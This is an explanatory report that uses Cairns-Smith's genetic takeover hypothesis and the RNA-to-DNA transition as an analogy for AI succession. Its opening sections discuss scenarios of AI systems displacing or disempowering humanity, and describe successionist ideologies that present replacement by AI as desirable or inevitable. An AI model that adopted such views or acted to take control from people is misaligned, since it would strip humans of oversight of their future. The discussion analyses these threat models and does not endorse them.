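# Genetic takeover by a new replicator as a model of AI succession

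## What do replicator, takeover and AI succession mean?

In a genetic takeover, a new hereditary material replaces an older one. The new material begins as a product of the organisms that use the older one, or as something dependent on them. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith put the idea forward in 1982. He argued that mineral crystals probably carried the first genes, and that DNA and RNA arose later as products of this mineral life and displaced it. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the biologist Richard Dawkins applied the same pattern to machines, which people build because they are useful and which might one day displace people. Whether the comparison holds depends a good deal on what counts as a hereditary material and on what "displace" means.

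### Replicators and carriers

A replicator is anything that leaves copies of itself and passes its variations on to them. A sheet of paper in a photocopier is a replicator, because a stray pen mark on it appears on every copy and on copies of those copies. A fire spreads from roof to roof but is not a replicator, because the heat and colour of each new blaze depend on the fuel there and not on anything peculiar to the parent fire. If some heritable variants leave more copies than others, natural selection follows.

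Dawkins introduced the term "replicator" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) because he wanted a word wider than "gene". He gave replicators three properties, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) lists as longevity, fecundity and copying-fidelity. Fecundity is the rate at which a replicator leaves copies, and fidelity is their accuracy. Longevity refers to the information in a replicator's structure, which survives in its descendants. A gene does not last long as a physical object, and it loses half of its substance each time a cell divides.

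Replicators mostly affect the world through something else. Genes build bodies, and a body that finds food and escapes predators leaves more copies of the genes inside it. Dawkins called the body a vehicle; "carrier" means the same and sits better with machines. A carrier is not itself a replicator, even when it has offspring, because changes to it stop with it: a dog that loses a leg still has four-legged puppies. Sex also breaks up and reshuffles the whole organism in every generation. (Where there is no sex, the entire genome can count as a single replicator, but the organism still does not.)

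A replicator can be called "self-replicating" even if something else does all the work of copying it. A strand of DNA on a glass slide does not replicate, because genes need elaborate molecular machinery to copy them, much as a document needs a photocopier.

Philosophers disagree about how broadly the concept of a replicator applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the criticism that Dawkins and his successors built features peculiar to genes into a theory meant to be general. Wilkins, Stanyon and Musgrave, in *Selection without replicators*, argue that selection at the origin of life began before there were any replicators. If they are right, selection produced replicators and only later came to work mainly through them.

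Dawkins coined the word "meme" for a unit of culture, such as a tune or a recipe, that spreads as people copy it from one mind or medium to another. Memes can be replicators without being alive since, as the essay *what is life at last* points out, ideas have no metabolism.

### DNA, RNA and protein

In a modern cell, DNA stores hereditary information and proteins carry out most of the chemistry. DNA is a long chain built from four kinds of chemical "letter", normally in two paired strands. Each letter pairs with only one other, so either strand is enough to reconstruct its partner. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and many of them are enzymes, which speed up specific reactions. RNA is a chain of letters much like DNA, but usually a single strand. The Salk Institute's *Modeling the origins of life* (2024) explains that RNA can, to some extent, both store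 hereditary information and speed up reactions.

To make a protein, enzymes first copy a stretch of DNA into messenger RNA. A ribosome, a large assembly of RNA and protein, then moves along the messenger RNA three letters at a time. Small transfer RNAs bring the amino acid that matches each triplet, and the ribosome joins the amino acids into a chain, which folds. Sequence information can pass from one nucleic acid (DNA or RNA) to another and from nucleic acid to protein, but not from protein back to nucleic acid, a rule called the central dogma. A change in an enzyme is therefore not copied into its gene, which is why proteins, despite their chemical versatility, do not serve as the cell's hereditary material.

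This arrangement makes the origin of life hard to explain. Cells need proteins to copy DNA, and they need DNA to specify those proteins. The ribosome, which makes every coded protein in the cell, itself contains proteins. Each part seems to need the others already in place, and all of them are very unlikely to have appeared together by chance.

The RNA world hypothesis avoids this circularity by proposing that in an early stage of life, before DNA and coded proteins existed, RNA was both the hereditary material and the catalyst. RNA can act as a template for its own copying because its letters pair as DNA's do. It can also fold up and speed reactions, and an RNA that does so is called a ribozyme. The ribosome is the most telling example, because the site where it joins amino acids together consists of RNA. On this account, proteins were a later product of RNA-based life, and DNA was a later,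 more stable store of hereditary information.

Higgs (2026), in *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?*, separates three claims that are often grouped together as the "RNA world". He thinks it virtually certain that RNA copying came before coded proteins, and nearly as certain that RNA once served as both gene and catalyst. The boldest claim, "RNA First", adds that no earlier genetic polymer or metabolism preceded RNA. He says the ribosome does not settle whether this is true, but he argues for it on other grounds. Cairns-Smith's mineral genes are compatible with an RNA world, since RNA could have taken over from them, but "RNA First" rules them out.

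Laboratory work gives some idea of what an RNA replicator requires. The Salk Institute describes experiments in which Gerald Joyce's group used ribozymes to copy a "hammerhead", a small RNA that cuts other RNAs. With a less accurate copier, the hammerheads drifted away from the original sequence over the generations and stopped working. With a more accurate one, they kept working, and new variants that were easier to copy appeared and came to dominate the population. The system showed copying, variation and heredity, although the experimenters supplied the ribozymes that did the copying. Such evolution requires copying accuracy above a threshold, which rises as the molecules get longer.

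A ribozyme that copies itself is harder to find. In *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026) report a 45-letter ribozyme, QT45, which they found by selection from pools of random sequences. In slightly alkaline ice, using three-letter building blocks, QT45 made its complementary strand in one reaction and a copy of itself from that complement in another. Each reaction yielded about 0.2 percent after 72 days. Accuracy for the complementary strand was 94.1 percent per letter, and only 10.9 percent of the full-length complements were free of error. Higgs takes QT45 to show that ribozymes can self-replicate, but Gianni, Kwok and colleagues say they have not yet joined the two reactions into a cycle, because the finished strands bind to each other and block further copying.

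### The analogy, and three fates for the incumbent

In this report, the incumbent is the older replicator and the newcomer is the one that may displace it. Organisms that carry the incumbent make the newcomer because it is useful to them, as a cell makes an enzyme. At some point the newcomer starts to replicate in its own right and pass on its variations, so selection can act on it directly. If it comes to do everything the incumbent did, the incumbent is no longer needed. In the case of AI, humans are the organisms and AI systems are the useful thing they make.

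The model fits AI succession only loosely, in at least two ways. First, humans are carriers, not replicators. Second, if machines displaced humans, human genes would be the replicators that lose out, while much of human culture might simply change carriers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, observe that beliefs and practices have always depended on human hosts to spread, and that AI is the first technology that could replace human thought in every role it plays in that process. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* adds that memes can already run on large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots.

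It is also unclear whether AI systems are replicators. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error from reward), thinks that they may not be. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with Patel, he describes a transition away from replicators to a world in which AIs design other AIs and everything comes about "by design and construction rather than by replication". AI could then replace humanity without a genetic takeover in the strict sense. But the contrast between design and replication is less sharp than he suggests. Engineers who copy a design, alter it and copy the result are passing on its variations. Only a system that its makers designed from scratch each time would clearly fall outside the definition of a replicator.

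"No longer needed" leaves open what becomes of the incumbent, and there are three possibilities.

The old replicator may be discarded, and the equivalent for humans would be extinction. Cairns-Smith's minerals would have been discarded, since no living cell has mineral genes, and so would any other genetic material that RNA replaced.

The old replicator may survive in a reduced role. If DNA took over from RNA, RNA stopped being the permanent store of genetic information, but it still carries genetic messages, brings amino acids to the ribosome and forms the ribosome's catalytic core. A cell would die without RNA, so a reduced role can still be indispensable, though nothing guarantees that it will be. Humans in a reduced role would live on in a civilisation run by other beings, whether or not those beings needed them.

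The two replicators may also coexist as equals, each leaving copies. Genes and memes are the closest familiar example, although memes depend on human hosts and so may not be equals. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) treats AI in roughly this way, as a second population alongside the human one. In its model, an individual is an AI instance (a fixed amount of computing power), its offspring are the instances carried into the next cycle, and 25 to 120 AI generations pass in each human generation. Instances earn revenue and attention, which can support more instances, but AI reproduction still depends partly on how humans respond.

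An argument that starts from one of these fates does not support a conclusion about another. For example, someone who cites RNA as the precedent has grounds to expect that humans would survive with less control, but that case gives no reason to expect that they would vanish.

### Succession and disempowerment

AI succession is the replacement of humans by AI systems as the beings that run and continue civilisation. Sutton, who calls succession inevitable, uses the word more broadly to include humans with technological enhancements. He gave Patel a four-step argument: no government or consensus represents humanity as a whole; researchers will work out how intelligence works; they will not stop at the human level; and over time the most intelligent things gain resources and power. The argument depends most on the last step, which is about power and includes nothing about copying.

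The term "succession" refers to an event and doesn't imply approval of it. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* uses "successionist" for ideologies that present humanity's replacement by AI as desirable, heroic or inevitable. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), which discusses the risk of people handing control of humanity's goals to AIs, notes that some successionists explicitly oppose human torment and destruction but are open to replacement by a digital species.

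Disempowerment is humans' loss of effective influence over their future, whether or not they survive. For Kulveit and colleagues, it means people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". They call it relative when people stay prosperous while their share of influence shrinks, and absolute when people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. There may be no sharp line between the two, and Kulveit and colleagues think the process could plausibly end in human extinction.

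Succession need not involve human extinction, however. Suppose that AI systems run every large company, ministry and laboratory and design their own replacements, while several billion people live comfortably on a public income. These people have children, play music and hold elections, but nothing they decide alters what the AI systems do. Succession has then taken place and humans are disempowered, although nobody has died. Kulveit and colleagues find a partial parallel in the Indigenous cultures of North America, which are in some ways more productive than ever but still marginal within modern states. Disempowerment can also happen without succession. If a handful of people used AI to rule everyone else, most of humanity would lose its influence, but humans would still be in charge.

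The word "takeover" can mislead because in writing about AI risk it usually suggests a sudden seizure of power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts such events with newer scenarios in which human influence gradually declines. A genetic takeover need not be sudden or hostile, and a new replicator that merely outcompeted the old one would qualify. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, has a similar fear that machines will quietly do better than people at everything without attacking them.

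The first questions are whether one genetic material has ever replaced another, what made the new one succeed or fail, and whether the change was gradual or abrupt. The next are whether present AI meets the same conditions and what a takeover would mean for human control of the future.

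## How did Cairns-Smith think nucleic acids replaced an earlier replicator?

Cairns-Smith first argued for a mineral gene in 1966, in *The origin of life and the nature of the primitive gene*. He developed the argument at length in *Genetic Takeover and the Mineral Origins of Life* (1982) and retold it for lay readers as a detective story in *Seven clues to the origin of life* (1985). He made two separate claims, that nucleic acids displaced an earlier genetic material and that this material was clay. Most of his reasoning supports only the first.

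### Why nucleotides seemed too hard to make

DNA and RNA are chains of nucleotides, each made of a chemical letter, a sugar and a phosphate group. A nucleotide can't join a chain until something has "primed" it with extra phosphate, which supplies the energy for the link. Cairns-Smith doubted that the early Earth could have made primed nucleotides in any quantity. Simple amino acids do form when chemists pass sparks through mixtures of gases, and the letter adenine forms from cyanide. The sugars in nucleotides are much harder to make. They form from formaldehyde only in concentrated solutions, mixed with nearly every other possible sugar, and the same conditions then destroy them.

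Cairns-Smith also looked up prices in a chemical supplier's catalogue. Glycine, the simplest amino acid, cost about a penny a gram, while primed DNA nucleotides cost about £300 a gram. Even that price was low, because the manufacturer started from biological material, so living things had already done most of the synthesis.

Cairns-Smith's 1982 book lists 14 hurdles between simple starting materials and a primed nucleotide. In *Seven clues* he allows ten small operations for each hurdle, such as pouring off a liquid or adding an acid at the right moment, which makes 140 operations in the right order. If unguided nature gets each one right one time in six, the chance of a complete run is the same as that of throwing 140 sixes in a row, about 1 in 10¹⁰⁹. One die thrown every second since the Earth formed would allow about 10¹⁵ runs of 140 throws, so success would take about 10⁹⁴ dice, far more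 than the roughly 10⁸⁰ electrons in the observed universe.

The one-in-six chance is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on the number of steps. By the same rules, throwing seven sixes in a row takes a few weeks, and throwing three takes a few minutes. The calculation is evidence against a long blind synthesis, but it would be much weaker evidence against a short route to nucleotides. The question was still open nearly twenty years later. In *Prebiotic Chemistry and the Origin of the RNA World*, Orgel (2004) thought it almost certain that there had once been an RNA world, and said the central problem for research on life's origin was how that world became established on the early Earth.

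Keeping past successes greatly improves the odds. A player who may keep each six and move on to the next throw would need about a quarter of an hour to get 140 sixes. Natural selection keeps successes in a similar way, because organisms pass on what worked. Cairns-Smith concluded that earlier organisms, which did not need nucleotides, must have evolved the ability to make them.

Cairns-Smith also saw evidence of an earlier replicator in the layout of modern metabolism. Cells build their components in stages, starting from about a dozen small molecules that are chemically close to carbon dioxide. Some amino acids are only one stage away, but making a nucleotide for DNA takes about a dozen and a half operations, with as many enzymes. If newer pathways were added to the ends of older ones, nucleotides came late. Evolution needs heredity from the start, so something else must have carried it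 before then.

This layout could also have arisen in the opposite order. Early organisms might have used ready-made nucleotides and then, as supplies ran out, evolved ways to make them from simpler and simpler ingredients. Cairns-Smith objected that many of the intermediates are unstable and may never have been available in the environment.

### The arch and the rope

The central parts of a modern cell, including its proteins and nucleic acids, all depend on one another. Cairns-Smith compared them to an arch of loose stones. The arch stands only when every stone is in place, but a builder can still assemble it one stone at a time by piling up a wall, laying the arch on top and then pulling out the stones underneath. Evolution can also remove parts, and an earlier genetic system could have supported the present one while it formed.

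In *The Blind Watchmaker*, Dawkins retold the arch story and called DNA a recent "usurper", perhaps the last of a series. The arch is a good argument that something is missing, but it doesn't identify what. For example, an RNA world could have served as the scaffolding for DNA and proteins.

Cairns-Smith compared a lineage to a rope. No fibre runs the whole length of a rope, so a rope can be hemp at one end and sisal at the other if sisal fibres are added as the hemp fibres run out. Similarly, the genes an organism passes on need not all be made of the same material, because they only have to produce, together, a body that helps them all. A lineage could start with mineral genes, then have both mineral and organic genes carrying heritable information, and end with only organic genes.

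If a new genetic material begins as something made by organisms that use the old one, the two materials need not have anything in common. Tim Tyler's essay *Genetic Takeover* explains that many people had expected any new genetic machinery to have to read the old genes. On that view, the first genetic material had to be a chemical relative of DNA, connected to it by a series of small modifications.

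### From clay to nucleic acid

Cairns-Smith wanted a first gene that needed no copying machinery, since such machinery would itself need genes to specify it. The surroundings would have to supply the building units, allow them to assemble, and favor some genes over others. Crystals assemble themselves from units in solution. These units constantly join and leave the surface, and those that join badly are more likely to leave, which corrects errors.

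Crystals also multiply, in a sense. Cairns-Smith uses the example of photographer's "hypo", a salt that dissolves readily in hot water. When the solution cools, it looks the same but is supersaturated, meaning it holds more salt than is stable. If one tiny crystal is dropped in, it grows and breaks, and the pieces go on growing until the excess salt runs out and the beaker is crowded with crystals. In the ground, water seeping through weathered rock renews the supply of dissolved material, and clay grows there all the time in enormous amounts.

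A perfectly regular crystal carries no information, so any information must be in its defects. Most clay minerals consist of very thin stacked layers. In kaolinite, the main mineral of china clay, each layer is a patchwork of areas that point in one of three directions. If every new layer copies the patchwork below it, the crystal can snap anywhere across the stack and both halves will still carry the pattern.

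Other clays could store information in the order of their layers. Such a crystal would have to grow only sideways and break through all its layers at once. Two layers of the type found in mica fit together in six ways, so a stack of 140 could hold about as much information as 180 letters of DNA.

Copying fails if the crystals grow or break in the wrong direction. It also fails if a defect makes the crystal much less stable, because error correction then removes it, so only defects that barely affect stability last. If the water is too rich in dissolved material, the crystal grows faster than errors can be corrected, and new defects bury the old ones. Real clays may fall well short of the ideal. Illite, one of Cairns-Smith's examples, often has only three or four layers, which allows at most about two hundred stackings.

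The defects must also affect how well a crystal grows and spreads. Cairns-Smith imagined two kinds of clay in the pores of sandstone. One has a shape that clogs the pores, which cuts off the water that feeds it, and it stops growing. The other is spindly and lets the water through, so it keeps growing, and bits of it break off and spread to other rocks. This is natural selection if crystals pass on the spindly shape. If the shape depends only on the local water, the clay is not a replicator.

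Even real selection might never get beyond simple shapes. Schulman and Winfree's *How crystals that sense and respond to their environments could evolve* points out that a clay genome may be simple enough to arise spontaneously yet have no obvious way to evolve into something more complex, and explores the problem in a general model of crystal growth. Cairns-Smith suggested that gene crystals came to favour the growth of other clays around them. These clays, which would have been the first bodies, held the gene crystals in place or protected them from changes in the water.

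The mineral organisms must next make organic molecules that help them. Some of this chemistry is easy. Under ultraviolet light, certain dissolved iron salts turn carbon dioxide into small molecules such as formic acid, and titanium dioxide containing some iron turns nitrogen into ammonia. The products could have been useful straight away. Formic acid steadies the acidity of a solution, and oxalic acid helps clay to form by keeping aluminium dissolved. The bases of nucleotides slip between clay layers, while the phosphate chains of activated nucleotides stick to the edges.

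Making larger molecules takes long sequences of reactions. Cairns-Smith thought that clay could replace a chemist's glassware, with selection shaping its tubes and fissures so that molecules moved through the reactions in a fixed order. This is the least developed part of the theory. Selection can spread the 140 operations over many generations only if the unfinished pathways already produce something useful. He suggested uses for simple molecules and for finished nucleotides, but offered much less for the intermediate stages. *The Sweet Crystal Hypothesis*, an essay that tries to fill this gap, reports a perception that he had not explained in much detail how organic material became involved.

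**A structural role.** The larger products might have included polysaccharides, long chains of sugar units. Organisms today use them to make slimes and jellies, and a slime of the right thickness could have kept a clay that needed to stay in the light from drying out or washing away. Cairns-Smith guessed that the forerunners of RNA were elaborate molecules of this kind. In his account, they were not yet copied, but they made good building material because matching stretches of different chains locked together.

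A chain that binds to a matching chain can also serve as a template for building one. Given a supply of units and the right conditions, copying could start by accident. Structures that evolved for one use often acquire another, as the cat's tongue did when it became a tool for cleaning fur. Heredity requires repeated copying, so the paired chains have to separate. The order of their units also has to affect the organism, for instance by changing how the chain folds. The difficulty of separating paired chains has so far kept the ribozyme QT45 from copying itself in a cycle.

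**Control.** Both genetic materials are now evolving in the same organisms, but nothing translates the information in the mineral genes into the new material, so the new genes have to start from scratch. Tyler's *Genetic Takeover* argues that a good deal of information can still pass to them. The old genes create the environment in which the new ones evolve, and if new parts replace old ones roughly one at a time, each has to do much the same job as the part it replaces.

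Cairns-Smith thought that, over a long time, the RNA-like chains came to help amino acids join together, which led to proteins. An organism could live on the new system alone only once all of that system's central machinery worked, including the genetic code. Until then the chains lacked autonomy, the ability to get themselves copied and maintained without the clay. A lineage that lost its clay too early would have died out.

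In Cairns-Smith's account, enzymes and organic membranes then replaced the clay apparatus. Once nucleic acids did everything the clay replicator had done, it was redundant and selection no longer maintained it. He attributed this to the strength of chemical bonds. A material that assembles itself easily in water also dissolves easily, whereas an organic molecule holds together once something has made it. Organic parts can therefore be much smaller than clay ones, enough to grip individual molecules.

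Clay would not have disappeared completely if it had kept even one function that no organic molecule could perform. RNA, for example, still has a function in the ribosome that proteins have not taken over. Critics ask why no trace of clay remains in our cells if it was once so important. A complete takeover would leave no trace, which answers the objection but also means that modern cells contain no direct evidence of clay genes.

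### Replacement within a lineage and replacement of a lineage

In the rope, a single line of descent continues from beginning to end while its genetic material changes completely. Organisms with mineral genes have descendants with a few organic genes as well, and much later descendants have only organic ones. The diagram in Tyler's *Genetic Takeover* shows this case. An organism makes the new substance through its metabolism, its offspring inherit it, and it gradually displaces the older genes.

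A new replicator could also form outside the organisms that supply its ingredients, perhaps in their waste, and acquire a body of its own. Two kinds of organism would then share an ecosystem, and one might drive the other to extinction. If the older organisms died out, the new ones would still have needed them in order to form, but would not be descended from them in the ordinary sense.

Selection works differently depending on whether the new replicator is part of the same organism as the old one or has a separate body. Genes in the same organism share its fate, so an organic gene that damaged the clay before it could take over the clay's functions would be lost along with the clay. A new replicator with a separate body doesn't face this constraint, at least once it no longer needs the old one's products. Less information is also likely to pass between replicators in separate bodies. Some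 cases are intermediate, because it can be hard to say whether a crust or slime that an organism makes is part of its body.

Cairns-Smith describes replacement both within a lineage and through competition between lineages. The new genetic system first arises and gains control inside mineral organisms. Free-living organisms without clay then outcompete everything else, and one species of them becomes the common ancestor of all life today.

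Cairns-Smith's theory only requires clay genes to have disappeared from our own line of descent, so mineral organisms could still exist on Earth. Modern organisms would be unlikely to eat them, and he thought it quite possible that simple ones are still forming all around us, unrecognised.

### Tests of crystal genes

When Cairns-Smith wrote *Seven clues*, he could cite one laboratory report of inheritance in clay. In 1981 Armin Weiss of the University of Munich described growing new layers between the existing layers of smectite, a clay that takes up water between its layers. The new layers had a similar electric charge density to the layers around them, and the resemblance lasted for more than 20 "generations". Weiss had not yet published the details in 1985. Cairns-Smith compared the result to putting the right amount of ink on a copy, because nobody knew whether the pattern of charges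 was also the same.

In *Test of Cairns-Smith's 'crystals-as-genes' hypothesis*, Bullard, Freudenthal and colleagues (2007) used fractal analysis to measure the arrangement of hillocks, small mounds on a crystal's surface where growth is active. They then cleaved "mother" crystals and let the pieces grow further in the presence of fluorescent dyes. The dyes produced glowing patterns in the "daughters", which the team could compare with the mothers.

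The daughter crystals had new defects as well as inherited ones. Bullard and colleagues concluded that the subject needs a molecular explanation of how dislocations (a type of fault in the crystal's structure) form. The rate at which new faults form is crucial for a crystal gene because each one is a mutation. If mutations arise too quickly, the old pattern disappears before selection can act on it. The experiment bears on clay only indirectly, because it needed crystals large enough to cleave and examine under a light microscope, and clay particles are smaller than a few thousandths of a millimetre.

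In 2012, Schulman, Yurke and Winfree tried a different material, crystals made of DNA tiles. These tiles are small blocks that chemists build from strands of DNA so that each fits only certain others. Each crystal repeated its arrangement of tiles as it grew, and breaking it created new ends from which the same arrangement could grow. This is essentially the cycle that Cairns-Smith had proposed, and it shows that growth and breakage can copy information. But because the tiles were designed to fit together selectively, the experiment cannot be used to estimate how accurately a natural clay would copy anything.

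Neither experiment could show that clays in the ground undergo selection, or that they ever made organic molecules that helped them, let alone that one genetic material replaced another. Cairns-Smith suggested looking for selection in harsh places where only clays with special properties survive. Clay that grows in an easy place shows very little, but there may be a harsher place next to it where mineral organisms that had evolved a little might turn up.

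He also kept looking for suitable crystals himself. A profile, *Graham Cairns Smith*, describes his work with colleagues on barium ferrites, whose structure repeats over remarkably long distances. In 1996 they proposed a new mechanism for these repeats and thought it might apply to other layered crystals. But half a century after the 1966 paper, only a handful of experiments had been done on crystal genes, according to svobodennarod.eu's *The idea that life began as clay crystals is 50 years old*, which calls the hypothesis almost impossible to test.

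### Takeover without clay

Few researchers now believe that clay was the first genetic material, but many still think it helped life begin. According to recent work that cites *The origin of life and the nature of the primitive gene*, smectite clays can adsorb, protect, concentrate and transform biological molecules. In *Genesis* (2005), the mineralogist Robert Hazen describes how James Ferris used clay as a catalyst to make RNA strands of ten nucleotides and later of more than fifty. Hazen also writes in *Scientific American* that minerals could have sheltered early molecules, held them in place and selected among them.

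None of this requires clay to have genes. If anything, it makes clay genes less necessary, because a mineral that links nucleotides together could help RNA get started without having any heredity of its own. But that still wouldn't explain where the nucleotides came from, which was Cairns-Smith's original problem.

Takeover has kept more support than clay as the starting material. *A. G. Cairns-Smith*, a survey of references to him in popular science, includes one by the physicist Paul Davies, who sees little experimental evidence for clay but thinks the principle of takeover is sound. *'Genesis'* (2010) keeps the takeover but changes the starting material from clay to matter that responds to fields.

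This is possible because the mechanism doesn't depend on any property unique to clay. A simple organic polymer could serve as the earlier replicator as well as a crystal could, provided it could reproduce and evolve.

Cairns-Smith never accepted that evolution began with RNA. In an interview, *Life's Crystal Code*, he maintained that an RNA world was too advanced to have been the first stage. A short and plausible route to nucleotides would undercut that view, and with it the main reason to suppose that RNA had a predecessor. DNA could still have displaced RNA later, and in that case the older material is known, because every living cell still uses RNA.

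## What evidence is there that genetic materials have been replaced?

The replacement of RNA by DNA has by far the best evidence, because every living cell contains both materials and biologists can study how cells make each one. Chemists have also proposed predecessors of RNA, but biologists know of no organism that uses one as its genes, so the case for them depends on chemistry that might have happened.

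### From RNA to DNA

DNA differs from RNA in two small ways. Its sugar has one fewer oxygen atom, and it uses the letter thymine (T) where RNA uses uracil (U). Thymine is uracil with a methyl group (one carbon atom and three hydrogens) attached. Cells make DNA's building blocks by altering RNA's.

An enzyme called ribonucleotide reductase removes the oxygen. It forms a free radical, a highly reactive group with an unpaired electron, on one of its own amino acids. The radical reacts with the sugar of an RNA nucleotide, and the sugar loses the oxygen as part of a water molecule. The enzyme then recovers the radical. Another enzyme, thymidylate synthase, later adds the methyl group to a uracil nucleotide that already has the DNA sugar.

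Almost every organism has a ribonucleotide reductase, an enzyme that turns RNA nucleotides into DNA nucleotides. *The Case for an Early Biological Origin of DNA* (Poole, Horinouchi and colleagues, 2014) reports that the exceptions are a handful of bacteria that live inside other cells and take DNA nucleotides from their hosts. Some versions of the enzyme need oxygen and others work only without it, but the catalytic part has the same basic structure in all of them. The simplest explanation is that organisms could already make RNA nucleotides when they began to make DNA, as a genetic takeover requires.

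The way cells make thymine suggests an intermediate stage. An organism with ribonucleotide reductase but no thymidylate synthase would have DNA that contained uracil. Some viruses that infect bacteria, such as PBS1 and PBS2, have such DNA today, which shows that this stage is possible. They may not be survivors of it, though, because their ancestors could have had ordinary DNA and switched to uracil later. Cytosine (C) slowly turns into uracil by itself, and in DNA that normally contains uracil, a repair enzyme can't distinguish the damage from a normal letter. Poole and colleagues mention wasteful repair as one possible reason for the change to thymine.

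Other parts of the cell look like relics of a time when RNA did more. The enzyme RNase P, which trims transfer RNAs, has a catalytic part made of RNA, like the ribosome's core. Higgs also points to cofactors, small molecules that many protein enzymes need to work, because several contain part of an RNA nucleotide. For example, ATP carries phosphate groups around the cell. Its adenine seems unnecessary for that job, but makes sense if ATP was originally a building block of RNA. Once many enzymes depend on a cofactor, changing it would disrupt them all, so it can outlast the RNA enzymes that first used it.

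Higgs admits that this argument is unsatisfying, because it explains why those ribozymes are missing but doesn't prove that they existed. Most known ribozymes act on RNA itself, not on the small molecules of metabolism. The relics are also more direct evidence that RNA was an early catalyst than that it was the genome. Still, an organism that depended on several long, specific RNAs needed some way to copy them, and RNA can serve as its own template.

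It is less certain whether protein enzymes came before DNA. Free radicals cut RNA indiscriminately, so a ribozyme that catalysed the reductase's reaction would probably destroy itself. If DNA synthesis always needed this reaction, protein enzymes came first. But Poole and colleagues also describe a simpler route. The enzyme deoxyriboaldolase breaks DNA's sugar into two small molecules, and the reaction can run backwards to build the sugar. Ribozymes could plausibly have carried out every step needed to make DNA nucleotides this way.

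Researchers have seen the backward reaction only outside living cells, because cells contain too little acetaldehyde, one of its two ingredients. But the genes for the breakdown pathway occur in all three domains of life (bacteria, archaea and eukaryotes). If early organisms made DNA using the backward reaction, ribonucleotide reductase replaced it later, and we can infer little about when DNA first appeared from the enzyme's presence in nearly all organisms. However, no known organism makes its DNA using the backward reaction now, so the reductase is still better evidence.

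### Did DNA copying arise twice?

If DNA replaced RNA before the last universal common ancestor (LUCA), the population from which all living cells descend, then LUCA's descendants should have inherited the same machinery for copying DNA. They did inherit the same kind of ribosome and the same kind of enzyme for copying DNA into RNA. But the main enzymes that copy DNA in bacteria have a completely different structure from those in archaea and eukaryotes. The enzymes that start each new strand with a short piece of RNA are also unrelated. *The Bacterial Replicative Helicase DnaB Evolved from a RecA Duplication* reaches a similar conclusion about the helicases, which unwind the two strands. The bacterial helicase apparently arose from a duplicated gene for another protein, after bacteria had split from the other lineages.

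This mismatch led Leipe, Aravind and Koonin (1999) to suggest, in *Did DNA replication evolve twice independently?*, that it did. According to *The Unfinished Reconstructed Nature of the Last Universal Common Ancestor*, they proposed that LUCA had a mixed genetic system of RNA and DNA, in which reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, played a central part. Full DNA replication would then have evolved once on the way to bacteria and once on the way to archaea and eukaryotes. If so, LUCA lived while both materials were in use, and two lineages completed the takeover separately.

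Modern enzymes make it more plausible that LUCA's genome was wholly or partly RNA. The enzymes that copy DNA into RNA can correct some of their mistakes, and they can also copy RNA. In plant cells they copy viroids, which are tiny infectious RNAs, and in animal cells they copy the hepatitis delta virus. Poole and colleagues think early cells might have maintained quite large RNA genomes with enzymes like these.

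Koonin himself later argued against an RNA-based LUCA. *The replication machinery of LUCA* (Koonin, Krupovic and colleagues, 2020) points out that some of the copying machinery is universal after all. All three domains have a ring-shaped clamp that holds the copying enzyme on the DNA, a device that loads the clamp, and a protein that binds single strands. LUCA also seems to have been about as complex as a modern bacterium, and Koonin and colleagues think such a cell probably had a DNA genome.

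Koonin and colleagues also propose that LUCA copied its genome with an ancestor of PolD, the enzyme most archaea use to copy their DNA. PolD's catalytic core is related to the enzyme that all cells use to copy DNA into RNA, and they propose that both descend from a protein that copied RNA into RNA. Bacteria later replaced the PolD ancestor with an unrelated enzyme. Eukaryotes and some archaea replaced it with another, PolB, which probably came from viruses. The eukaryotic version of PolB still has a section at one end that matches the end of PolD, as one would expect if the new enzyme had recombined with the old one.

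Poole and colleagues show that the mismatched enzymes could have arisen either because each lineage invented its own machinery or because one lineage swapped its machinery. Such swaps do happen. In most eukaryotes, the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy, make RNA with an enzyme that apparently came from a virus, while one group of single-celled eukaryotes still has the older bacterial type. Together with the universal parts, these swaps make a DNA-based LUCA more likely.

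The question isn't settled, and *The Possible Crystallization Process in the Origin of Bacteria, Archaea, Viruses* still proposes that the two sets of machinery evolved separately. The dispute is mainly about whether DNA took over once or twice. It doesn't independently test whether RNA came first, because Koonin and colleagues assume an earlier stage with RNA genomes and proteins. The relationship between PolD and the RNA-making enzyme fits that assumption but doesn't prove it.

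### A viral origin for DNA

The biologist Patrick Forterre has proposed that DNA first evolved in viruses. Cells with RNA genomes would have had enzymes that cut up the RNA of invading viruses. A virus could have escaped these enzymes by chemically altering its genetic material, for instance by removing an oxygen atom from each sugar. Many viruses today evade their hosts' defences by modifying their DNA. Cells would later have picked up the virus's enzymes for making and copying DNA, and the virus would have lost its advantage.

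In the original version, three DNA viruses converted three lines of RNA cells, one for each domain of life. In his comments in *The Last Universal Common Ancestor*, Forterre says he had come to prefer a simpler version with two viruses and two lines of cells. He had proposed three partly because archaea and eukaryotes use very different enzymes to untangle their DNA, but new findings suggested that their common ancestor might already have had some of these enzymes.

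The proposal makes sense of a puzzling variety among enzymes that do the same job. Cells have two unrelated kinds of thymidylate synthase, for example, as well as the unrelated copying enzymes. *Origin and Evolution of DNA and DNA Replication Machineries* concludes that several of the activities needed for DNA evolved independently more than once. We would expect roughly this variety if many viruses evolved their own ways of using DNA and different cells acquired enzymes from different viruses. Poole and colleagues think other models don't fully account for it.

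Koonin (2006), in *Temporal order of evolution of DNA replication systems*, found that viruses of bacteria mostly use PolB, the archaeal type of copying enzyme, even though their hosts copy DNA with a different one. This is hard to explain if the viruses simply took their enzymes from their hosts. The viral enzymes seem to have a long history of their own.

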